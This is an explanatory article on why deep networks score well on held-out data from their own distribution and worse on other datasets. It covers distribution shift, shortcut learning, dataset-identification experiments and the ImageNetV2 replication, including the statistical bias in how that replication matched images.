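# Why deep networks do well on their own data distribution and worse on other datasets

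## Generalising within a distribution and beyond it

In machine learning, generalisation means how well a model performs on examples it was not trained on. A deep neural network is a model that chains together many simple calculations, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training tunes the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Researchers usually measure generalisation by setting aside a random part of the same dataset and scoring the network on it, and deep networks often do very well on this test. The same network often scores much lower on a second dataset for the same task, such as photographs from another website or scans from another hospital, where the mathematical guarantee that comes with the first test does not apply.

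### What a held-out test measures

Take the task of telling from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia. The image is the input, X, and the correct answer is the label, Y. A data distribution, P(X,Y), gives the probability of every pairing of an image with a label, so it covers both the images that turn up and the labels that go with them. Nobody gets to see P itself, only a sample from it. Scoring a model h requires a loss, a price for each mistake, and in classification the usual price is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its expected loss on a new example from P:

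R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]

With 0-1 loss, the risk is the long-run error rate. The empirical risk is the average loss on a given set of examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the usual way to train, searches for the weights that minimise this average on the training set.

A low training error is weak evidence that a model will do well on examples it has not seen. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a program that predicts from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. If the program can memorise any table of answers, it can train on half the students and get all of them right. It can still only guess for the other half, so its error rate across all students is at least one in four.

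The remedy is to shuffle the dataset, train the model on one part and score it on the held-out rest. This works under the i.i.d. assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Any held-out example could then just as well have been a future one, so the error rate on the held-out part is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, puts a number on how good that estimate is. On each test example a fixed model is either right or wrong, so n test examples amount to n flips of a coin whose bias is the unknown error rate. Write R̂(h) for the error rate on the test set. For any small probability δ, with probability at least 1 − δ,

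|R(h) − R̂(h)| < √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With n = 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136, so measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 points. The formula does not depend on the number of weights or the difficulty of the task, which is a large part of why people trust held-out scores.

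The model must be fixed before the test examples are used. In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026), who works on small samples of brain scans, adds a penalty to the bound when the same data are used for both fitting and testing. Choosing among models on the test set also widens the margin of error. Someone who tries 1,000 models on one test set and reports the best must replace ln(2/δ) with ln(2,000/δ), which widens the margin from 1.4 points to 2.3. Seldin argues that this kind of repeated selection has made many popular public datasets much less reliable for testing, a claim that can itself be tested.

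### Why the guarantee stops at P

Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee about examples from another distribution Q. Seldin illustrates this with a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter.

A small construction shows that the trouble goes deeper than a missing theorem. Let the input be a single number. Every training input lies between 0 and 1 (this region, where P puts its probability, is the support of P), and the label is "yes" above 0.5 and "no" below. Two rules fit these data perfectly:

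- Rule A: "yes" for everything above 0.5.
- Rule B: "yes" between 0.5 and 1.5, "no" everywhere else.

When the new inputs lie between 2 and 3 instead, rule A labels all of them "yes" and rule B labels all of them "no". The training set is the same under both rules, so training produces the same network. If that network is right on 80% of the new inputs under rule A, it is right on 20% of them under rule B. Its accuracy averaged over the two rules is therefore 50%, whatever the training algorithm. The average would still be 50% with a billion more training examples between 0 and 1, even if the held-out score were perfect under both rules.

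Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* that the problem is general. For any three yes/no rules over an infinite list of possible inputs, there is a way to divide the inputs into training and test sets so that every learner fails on at least one of the rules. Since there are only two answers, at least two of the three rules agree at each input, so some pair must agree on infinitely many inputs. If the training set is drawn only from those inputs, no learner can tell that pair apart, however large the training set is. Their everyday example is arithmetic, where a model may fit five-digit addition perfectly and fail on six-digit numbers.

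Unlabelled examples from Q are also not enough, in general, to estimate a model's accuracy on Q. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that when two labellings of the new inputs both fit the evidence, no method can estimate every model's accuracy on those inputs without further assumptions.

This argument concerns the worst case, and real hospitals need not behave like rule B. Pneumonia looks much the same in the next town, so a network that favours simple continuations would learn rule A and be right. But the argument does show that success on Q depends on some assumption about how the new data resemble the old. A held-out split of the old data can't show whether that assumption holds for actual photographs or patients, but a labelled sample from Q can, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to that sample too, with Q in place of P.

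### Two different gaps

Suppose a network gets 100% on its training images, 94% on held-out images from the same hospital and 79% on images from another hospital. The 6-point difference between the training and held-out scores is the train-test gap. It comes from overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the particular sample, and a larger sample usually shrinks it. The held-out images are in-distribution (ID), and those from the other hospital are out-of-distribution (OOD). The 15-point difference between their scores is the OOD gap.

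The network was trained on neither test set, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the 15-point difference between them. A network can have almost no train-test gap and still have a very large out-of-distribution (OOD) gap.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X,Y), equals P(X)·P(Y|X), the distribution of inputs times the probability of each label given the input. It also equals P(Y)·P(X|Y), the class proportions times the distribution of inputs within each class. The common names for distribution shifts depend on which of these factors changes.

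**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of inputs but not the relation between input and label. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier's accuracy may change a lot. Suppose a model errs on 2% of its training distribution, and all those errors fall in a group that makes up 4% of it. On a new dataset consisting only of that group, the model's error rate would be 50%.

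Many methods assume covariate shift, but that assumption alone doesn't guarantee that a model will do well on new data. In the number example, the labelling rule stays the same from training to test in both worlds, so both are pure covariate shift, yet the learner cannot know which world it is in. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a guarantee also requires the old and new inputs to be similar and some single model to do well on both. The paper also showed that a popular correction, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, can greatly help on one task and seriously hurt performance on another that looks identical from the training data.

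**Label shift** is a change in the proportions of the classes while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a medical study that recruits equal numbers of infected and healthy people, although few people in the general population are infected.

**Concept shift** changes the relation between input and label. The same paper's example is a classifier that sorts news into local and world. The articles may be identical, but which ones count as local depends on where the newspaper is. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest kind of shift for any learning system, since no model can be robust to arbitrary changes in the right answer. The model needs new information, such as new labels.

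Real datasets mix all three kinds of shift, and the categories overlap. A faint shadow on the lung is more likely to be pneumonia in a dataset where half the patients have the disease than in one where 1% do. Label shift therefore usually changes P(Y|X) as well as P(Y).

### The cow and the pasture

Most cows in photographs stand on grass, so a network can learn to recognise them by the animal's shape or by the pasture. The shape is a core feature because it predicts the label wherever the picture is taken. The link between pasture and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training photographs but weakens or reverses elsewhere. A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation is called a shortcut.

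A spurious correlation can be real. Cows do stand on grass, so a grass detector is a decent cow detector in dairy country, but it fails on the beach. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) repeats the example of a network that is likely to mistake a cow on sand for a camel. For the whole image, this is covariate shift, because a cow on sand is still a cow. For a network that uses only the background, the relation between its evidence and the right answer has changed.

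Formal definitions differ a little. Barsbey and colleagues split the input into a core part, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test, and a spurious part, whose distribution given the label changes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) uses a stricter definition. In training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, and in use it must carry none. If the animal's shape already determines every training label, the pasture adds no information and does not count as spurious under this definition. A network could still rely on the pasture, so the looser definition is more useful for the cow example.

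A held-out split cannot expose a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The held-out pictures had the same layout, so all three rules worked on them too. The network did well on these pictures but did no better than chance once position no longer predicted the class, because it had learned to classify the objects by where they were.

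Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) may even favour the worse rule. Tanaka and colleagues describe a toy example with one relevant and one irrelevant feature. The irrelevant feature's link to the class reverses at test time. The model that fits every training point gets every test point wrong, while a model that misclassifies two training points classifies the whole test set correctly.

### Testing across datasets

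To measure what a network loses away from home, researchers run a cross-dataset evaluation. They take several separately collected datasets for one task, split each into a training part and a test part, train one model per dataset, and score every model on every test part without retraining. The scores fill a matrix. Here is an invented one for three hospitals, with accuracy in per cent:

| Source of training data | Test at A | Test at B | Test at C |
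|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 94 | 85 | 75 |
| Hospital B | 88 | 90 | 74 |
| Hospital C | 88 | 83 | 82 |

The diagonal cells show ID scores and the others show OOD scores. In the top row, A's model scores 19 points lower at C than at A. But C's own model scores only 82% at C, which suggests that the scans there are harder to read, and A's model scores 7 points below that. C's model scores 6 points higher at A than at C, so its OOD gap is minus 6.

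Comparing results within a column holds the difficulty of the test fixed. However, C's model may be poor because C supplied few training images, so the training sets should be of similar size. With 500 test scans per hospital, the 95% margin on each cell is about 6 points, so a difference of 7 points could still be noise.

A model can be less accurate on a second dataset because the two datasets follow different labelling rules. For example, radiologists at hospital B might label a certain faint shadow as pneumonia when those at hospital A do not. If 5% of scans show the shadow, a model that reproduces A's judgement perfectly loses 5 percentage points of accuracy at B.

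A change in class proportions can raise or lower a model's accuracy even when its accuracy within each class stays the same. For example, a model that correctly identifies 80% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones is 87.5% accurate when half the patients are ill and almost 95% accurate when 1% are ill. But the share of its positive results that are correct drops from 94% to 14%.

The decision threshold causes similar confusion. Most classifiers output a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which it counts as a "yes". Suppose three ill patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, and the cut-off is 0.5. The model classifies three of the five correctly. If a new scanner halves every score, the order of the patients stays the same, but all the scores fall below 0.5 and the model misses every ill patient.

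For this reason medical studies often report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. In the example there are six pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, and the ill patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83, both before and after the change of scanner. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and changing only the class proportions doesn't affect it, but harder cases and different labelling rules do. A hospital still needs a cut-off to make decisions, and even if the model's AUC is as high there as it was on the original data, the hospital can keep sending ill patients home until someone resets the cut-off using local data.

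## Image datasets that a network can tell apart

Researchers can detect peculiarities of a dataset that a held-out score doesn't reveal by mixing images from several datasets and training a classifier to name the dataset each image came from. If all the datasets were samples from one distribution, no classifier could beat guessing on new images, but classifiers have done so easily since 2011. On its own, the test doesn't show that these peculiarities are why a model trained on one dataset does worse on another.

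### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros presented the test as a game called "Name That Dataset" in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011). They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets popular at the time and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of fixed image measurements for each class. It identified the right dataset for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Its accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training images.

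This is partly unsurprising, because the datasets contain different kinds of pictures. COIL-100 shows household objects on a black background, and others lean towards city scenes or professional photography. So Torralba and Efros repeated the game using only cars cropped from pictures in five datasets. The classifier still got 61% right, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had a lot of racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the car in LabelMe.

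They then ran a cross-dataset evaluation on six datasets. The task was to find the images that contain a car, or in a second version a person. Each classifier trained on 500 images with the object and 2,000 without. The score was average precision, which is high when the images that do contain a car come at the top of the classifier's ranking. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would score about 5 here. Averaged over the six training sets, the score for cars was 53.4 on the home dataset and 27.5 on the others. Here is part of the matrix, with home scores in bold:

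| Object and training set | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Mean of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, SUN09 | **28.2** | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| Car, PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| Car, ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Car, Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
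| Person, PASCAL | 11.9 | 11.1 | **20.7** | 13.6 | 48.3 | 50.5 | 27.1 |
| Person, ImageNet | 8.9 | 11.1 | 11.8 | **20.7** | 76.7 | 61.0 | 33.9 |
| Person, Caltech-101 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 17.3 | 22.5 | **99.6** | 65.8 | 25.0 |

Caltech-101 is so easy that it inflates the average score for training and testing on the same dataset. Without it, the averages for cars are 44.6 on the same dataset and 24.7 on other datasets, which is still a drop of 45%.

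Some classifiers scored higher on other datasets than on their own. The person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 elsewhere, an OOD gap of minus 13 points. Differences in test difficulty explain most of this. That classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 because the test was easy, but Caltech-101's own classifier scored 99.6. Even on the same test set, the classifier trained on that dataset doesn't always score highest. On PASCAL, ImageNet's car classifier narrowly beat PASCAL's own, 36.0 to 35.2.

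Torralba and Efros suspected four causes of dataset bias. Selection bias comes from how pictures are chosen, for instance by keyword search. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits. In an image search for "mug", for example, nearly all the handles pointed right. Label bias arises when one person writes "grass" where another writes "lawn". Negative-set bias comes from the pictures *without* the object, such as those a car classifier uses to learn what isn't a car.

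To test the negative set, they kept each dataset's test cars but took the non-cars from all six datasets. The average precision of the car detectors, which also locate the car, fell from 67.6 to 53.8 on SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 on LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 on PASCAL. On ImageNet it rose slightly. The SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL detectors had evidently learned to separate cars from the kinds of non-car in their own datasets, which is easier than separating cars from everything else.

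None of these models was a deep network. People had designed the image measurements by hand, and training only determined how to combine them. The training sets were also tiny by later standards, so it was unclear whether deep networks and much broader datasets would eliminate the problem.

### The game with deep networks

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) replayed the game with six much larger datasets that researchers use to train general-purpose vision models. Their main experiment used three: YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). They trained a network with 27 million weights on a million images from each. It named the right dataset for 84.7% of 30,000 held-out images, with a margin of error of less than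 one percentage point. Random guessing would get 33.3%.

They also tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and it was above 80% in 16 cases. The four exceptions are the combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION, a set of 2 billion captioned images. Both datasets come from Common Crawl, and their makers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a text fit together, to keep images that match their captions well. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset and guessed at random between these two would score 66.7%, and the four results lie between 62.8% and 72.1%. This suggests that much of what makes a dataset recognisable comes from where its makers collected images and how they filtered them.

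Even old or small networks can do the task. AlexNet, a design from 2012, reached 77.8% accuracy, and a network with only 7,000 weights reached 72.4%. People do much worse. Liu and He asked 20 machine-learning researchers to classify 100 images each and let them browse labelled training images for as long as they liked. The researchers averaged 45.4%.

The network must have found patterns that recur across each real dataset, rather than just memorising which training image belongs to which dataset. Liu and He ran a control in which it could only memorise, using three "pseudo-datasets" drawn at random from YFCC alone. With 10,000 images in each, and no random distortion of the images during training, the network got 100% of its training images right but only 33% of held-out images, which is chance. With 100,000 images in each, it failed to learn even the training set. On the real datasets,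 held-out accuracy rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per dataset to 84.7% with a million.

### What the signature consists of

Liu and He could not say what those patterns were. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) looked for them by converting every image from YFCC, CC and DataComp into a version that keeps only some of its information, training a new classifier on the converted images, and measuring how often it could still identify which dataset an image came from.

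| What remains of the image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0 |
| Patches of 16 by 16 pixels, shuffled in a fixed order | 81.2 |
| Fine detail only | 79.2 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1 |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8 |
| Names and positions of objects | 61.9 |
| The average colour | 48.5 |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3 |

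These figures can't be added up because they overlap, since an outline also shows what the object is. But they do show that more than one feature distinguishes the datasets. Even average colour helps, because YFCC's pictures are darker than the others.

The caption result is the best evidence that the datasets differ in what they show, because captions don't carry traces of the camera or file format. Zeng and colleagues found many outdoor scenes and groups of people in YFCC, and many products, logos and plain white backgrounds in DataComp, with CC in between. They attribute this to the sources. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users upload personal photographs and landscapes, while DataComp's come from web pages, which are full of advertising. DataComp's makers also selected images that resemble those in ImageNet, which tend to show one object in the middle.

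Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that most of the accuracy comes from differences in the images' original resolution. Every image is resized to 224 by 224 pixels before it reaches the network, but shrinking a large image leaves different traces from enlarging a small one. These traces would explain how a network with 7,000 weights can identify which dataset an image came from more accurately than 20 researchers could.

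Trained classifiers assigned 746 to 831 of 1,000 computer-generated textures to DataComp, depending on the network. The textures depicted nothing, but they were 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. Accuracy fell by 13 to 18 points when all the real images were shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged to 224 to blur traces of their original size. Other classifiers were trained only on the difference between each image and a copy that had been shrunk and enlarged again. They reached 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly better than classifiers trained on the intact images.

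The texture experiment is convincing evidence that the networks respond to size when they have no other cue. The other two experiments are harder to interpret, because shrinking an image to 112 pixels also destroys fine detail in the scene, and the difference between an image and its blurred copy still contains the edges of objects. Resolution clearly contributes to the signature but may not make up most of it.

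To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, a network that learned to group similar images without labels. The best matching of clusters to the three datasets gave 47% accuracy, not far above chance. They conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than earlier work suggested.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also tested clustering on a mix of DataComp images and copies that another model had sharpened and enlarged. Clustering couldn't separate the copies from the originals (50%, exactly chance), but a simple classifier using the same DINOv2 features got 77% right. They count this in favour of clustering, since the copies show the same things as the originals. But it also means that clustering can miss a difference that is present in the features, and it could miss a real difference in content in the same way if the images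 vary more in other respects. Zeng and colleagues got 64% from captions alone, so 47% is probably too low as a measure of content, and 85% is certainly too high.

### Why a signature need not do harm

If a classifier can tell two datasets apart very well, we can infer less than one might expect about how a model trained on one of them to recognise cars will perform on the other.

The total variation distance between two distributions, TV(P,Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of examples. When half the examples come from P and half from Q, the best possible classifier names the source correctly with probability

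a = ½ + ½ TV(P,Q)

The examples that the car model gets wrong are one such set, so its error rates on P and Q can differ by at most TV(P,Q), which equals 2a − 1. If no classifier can tell the two datasets apart, even when given the labels, a is ½ and there is no OOD gap. A higher a allows a larger gap but doesn't imply one. One of Liu and He's classifiers could tell ImageNet's validation images from a later re-collection of them with 81.8% accuracy, which is compatible with an OOD gap of zero or of 64 points.

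The signature's effect on accuracy depends largely on whether it is correlated with the label in the training data. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of sheep, from two websites. If each site supplied half of the cows and half of the sheep, recognising the site does not help the network recognise the animal. If one site supplied 900 of the cows and only 100 of the sheep, a network that recognises the site and ignores the animal is right 90% of the time. The accuracy of this shortcut drops to 50% on new data where each site supplies equal numbers of cows and sheep. The same can happen in medicine when one hospital supplies most of the pneumonia scans.

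Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, ran nearly this experiment with JPEG compression, which people often can't see. They studied 47 trained encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Using the numbers from encoders trained on captioned images, a simple classifier could identify which of six compression settings had been applied to an image with more than 80% accuracy. Ramos and colleagues then classified each test image by its content, using the training images whose numbers were most similar.

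Accuracy typically fell only slightly when all the training images had one compression setting and the test image had another, or when the settings were assigned at random. For the more sensitive encoders, it fell a lot when the test image shared its setting with training images of the wrong classes but not with those of its own class. The trace of the compression setting was equally easy to detect in all of these conditions, so the large drop depended on which classes shared the test image's setting.

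The extreme condition is artificial, because the experimenters built a separate training set around each test image, but less contrived datasets can have the same fault. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) describes an earlier comparison of object-recognition benchmarks in which classifiers did better than chance at naming the object from a small, apparently blank patch of background. The effect was strongest in datasets photographed under controlled conditions, such as COIL-20, where the way each object was photographed had left some trace in the background.

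A signature can also reflect what a dataset lacks. If most of the training cars are racing cars, a model may fail on family cars because it saw too few of them, even if it never used the signature as a cue. How much the missing examples matter depends on the task.

Liu and He's results illustrate this dependence. Their six datasets have no labels in common, so they compared networks on tasks that don't need labels. One task was to recognise two distorted versions of the same image as a pair. On DataComp, a network trained on YFCC had a loss of 2.668, 51% higher than the 1.772 of a network trained on DataComp. Another task was to fill in hidden parts of an image. The YFCC network's loss on DataComp was then 0.320, 5% higher than the DataComp network's 0.306, and a network trained on LAION did as well as the one trained on DataComp. The two kinds of loss have different scales, so the percentages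 are only roughly comparable, but YFCC and DataComp are equally easy to tell apart in both cases.

Classifiers can tell text datasets apart too. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) studied collections of web pages for training language models, all filtered from Common Crawl. A classifier could tell three of them apart, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, with 74.8% accuracy. They also trained a small language model on each collection and measured its perplexity on the others. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.

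A model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages, had a perplexity of 57.2 on the DCLM-Baseline collection, 77% higher than the 32.3 of a model trained on DCLM-Baseline. The DCLM-Baseline model had a perplexity of 28.9 on FineWeb-Edu, 22% higher than the FineWeb-Edu model's 23.7. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two collections apart is a single number for the pair, so it can't predict two such different increases.

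In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the game to the output of language models. They gave the same prompts to five chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and trained a classifier to identify which chatbot wrote each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In related tests, accuracy stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the answers.

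Language models can also be recognisable from their text without one being worse than another. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models with a billion weights each on identical data. Three of them differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Their scores on standard tasks were nearly identical, but a classifier could identify which of the three had written a text 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

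A classifier's ability to recognise a dataset is therefore not enough to show that the dataset's signature causes an OOD gap. The gap must appear on the task being studied, when the model is compared with one trained on the new dataset with the same number of examples and the same labelling rules. The signature must also predict the label in the training data, and predict it less well or in reverse in the new data. Even then, the model may not use the signature. The most direct check is to change the signature without changing the object, for instance by recompressing the image or swapping its background, and see whether the model's output changes. Retraining on data in which every source contributes the same mix of classes would then show how much of the gap the signature had caused.

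## ImageNet's test set collected a second time

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image classification in the 2010s. Its main version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The official test set isn't available, so researchers score their models on the validation images, as *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) points out. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the best top-5 error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct class is not among the model's five best guesses.

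By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years choosing designs and settings by their scores on the same images, so some of the progress might have been overfitting to those images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs et al., 2019) checked this with a new test set, ImageNetV2, collected in the same way as the old one. Every model tested did worse on the new set, but overfitting to the old images was probably not the main reason.

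### Repeating the procedure

Recht and colleagues took candidate pictures from Flickr, ImageNet's source, using similar searches and upload dates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then viewed the pictures in grids of 48 and selected those that showed a given class, such as goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so those have selection frequencies too.

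Recht and colleagues used these selection frequencies to make the new test set as hard as the old one. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. They chose ten pictures for each class, or 10,000 in all. They also checked the pictures and removed any with wrong labels.

Here are some of the results. Fisher vectors are a method from before deep learning, and the other four models are deep networks.

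| Model | Old images (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

With 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point, so chance can't explain drops of this size. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which is between the winning scores of 2013 and 2014. Recht and colleagues also collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, and accuracy there fell by 3 to 15 points. Neither retuning the models nor training them on part of a new test set explained the drops.

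### Had researchers overfitted the old images?

The drop in a model's accuracy is the sum of three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how much repeated selection has inflated the old score. The distribution gap is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. The two gaps can't be separated for a single model, but comparing many models helps. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the old images. If that tuning had mostly exploited chance features of those images, later models would have improved on the old test set but hardly at all on the new one.

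They improved on both. The ranking barely changed: ResNet-152 was 21st on both test sets, and the model that was fourth on the old images came first on the new ones. Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each extra point on the old test set thus came with slightly more than one extra point on the new one. This gives little support to Seldin's claim that repeated selection has made popular public datasets much less reliable, at least for ranking models. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar finding from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Teams there can see their scores on a public test set as they work, yet the public ranking predicted the ranking on hidden data very well.

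This argument can't rule out overfitting in which tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, since the ranking would be just as stable. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that testing for it would probably require a truly i.i.d. second sample, which ImageNet's makers did not set aside.

They had better evidence for a distribution gap. From the same candidate pictures they built two more test sets, which differed only in how often workers had selected the images. The set matched to ImageNet had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the old images. One of the additional sets used only pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7. Its average was 0.85, and accuracy dropped by only 3.2 points. The other used the ten most-selected pictures in each class. Its average was 0.93, and accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three sets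 contain correctly labelled Flickr pictures, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them, about as much as it varied among all the tested convolutional networks that outperformed AlexNet.

ImageNet's original test images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been slightly easier, but models scored 12 points lower on it.

### Noise in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a picture. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. If we flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads every time, their records match those of the rigged coins, but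 on the next ten flips they will land heads about half the time.

Most of the Flickr candidates were worse pictures than those in ImageNet, which had already been through one selection. A candidate that eight of ten workers selected was therefore quite likely to be a mediocre picture whose score was too high by chance, while an ImageNet picture with the same score was more likely to be a good one whose score was too low.

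A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the Flickr candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans higher, in ImageNet. If n workers judge each picture, the selection frequencies in the "matched" set follow a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr's distribution

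With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the mixture comes from the unfiltered Flickr distribution. With 40 workers, the share is still 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were harder for people to recognise. Both figures are higher than before, probably because they screened their workers. The bias also showed up in the original data. When they repeated the matching with only five of the original judgements per picture, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

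The last step was to reweight ImageNetV2 so that its selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. Using the new measurements directly cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. But frequencies estimated from 40 judgements are also noisy, and correcting for that noise with a fitted statistical model reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. A second correction method, which makes different assumptions, reduced it to 4.6 points.

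The remaining drop could be even smaller. Some workers click more readily than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Two groups of workers, years apart, had also approved the old images, while only one group approved the new ones. The remaining drop includes the effects of both overfitting and any other difference between the datasets, so neither can account for much of the original drop unless the two partly cancel.

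The models were still partly at fault, since they got more of the new pictures wrong and people could still identify most of those pictures. On CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people were about as accurate on the new images as on the old ones, while the models did worse. But most of the drop on ImageNetV2 resembles the invented case of hospital C, whose scans were harder to read.

### Pictures with several labels, or the wrong one

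ImageNet gives each picture one label, although many pictures show several objects. A model that answers "desk" for a picture labelled "computer mouse" is marked wrong even if the picture shows both. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled ImageNetV2 and found two or more valid labels for nearly half its pictures. Models were less accurate on these than on pictures with a single label. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to such pictures being more common there than in the original test set. Workers may be less likely to select a picture in which the object is one of many, so this explanation may overlap with Engstrom and colleagues', and the two effects can't simply be added.

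In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Correcting them raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, from 72.5% to 77.6%, but the accuracy of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, stayed at about 91%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of ImageNet's labelling patterns and mistakes. On images with one correct label that differed from ImageNet's, EVA-02 gave the correct label only 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4. A high in-distribution score can therefore partly reflect skill at predicting a dataset's errors.

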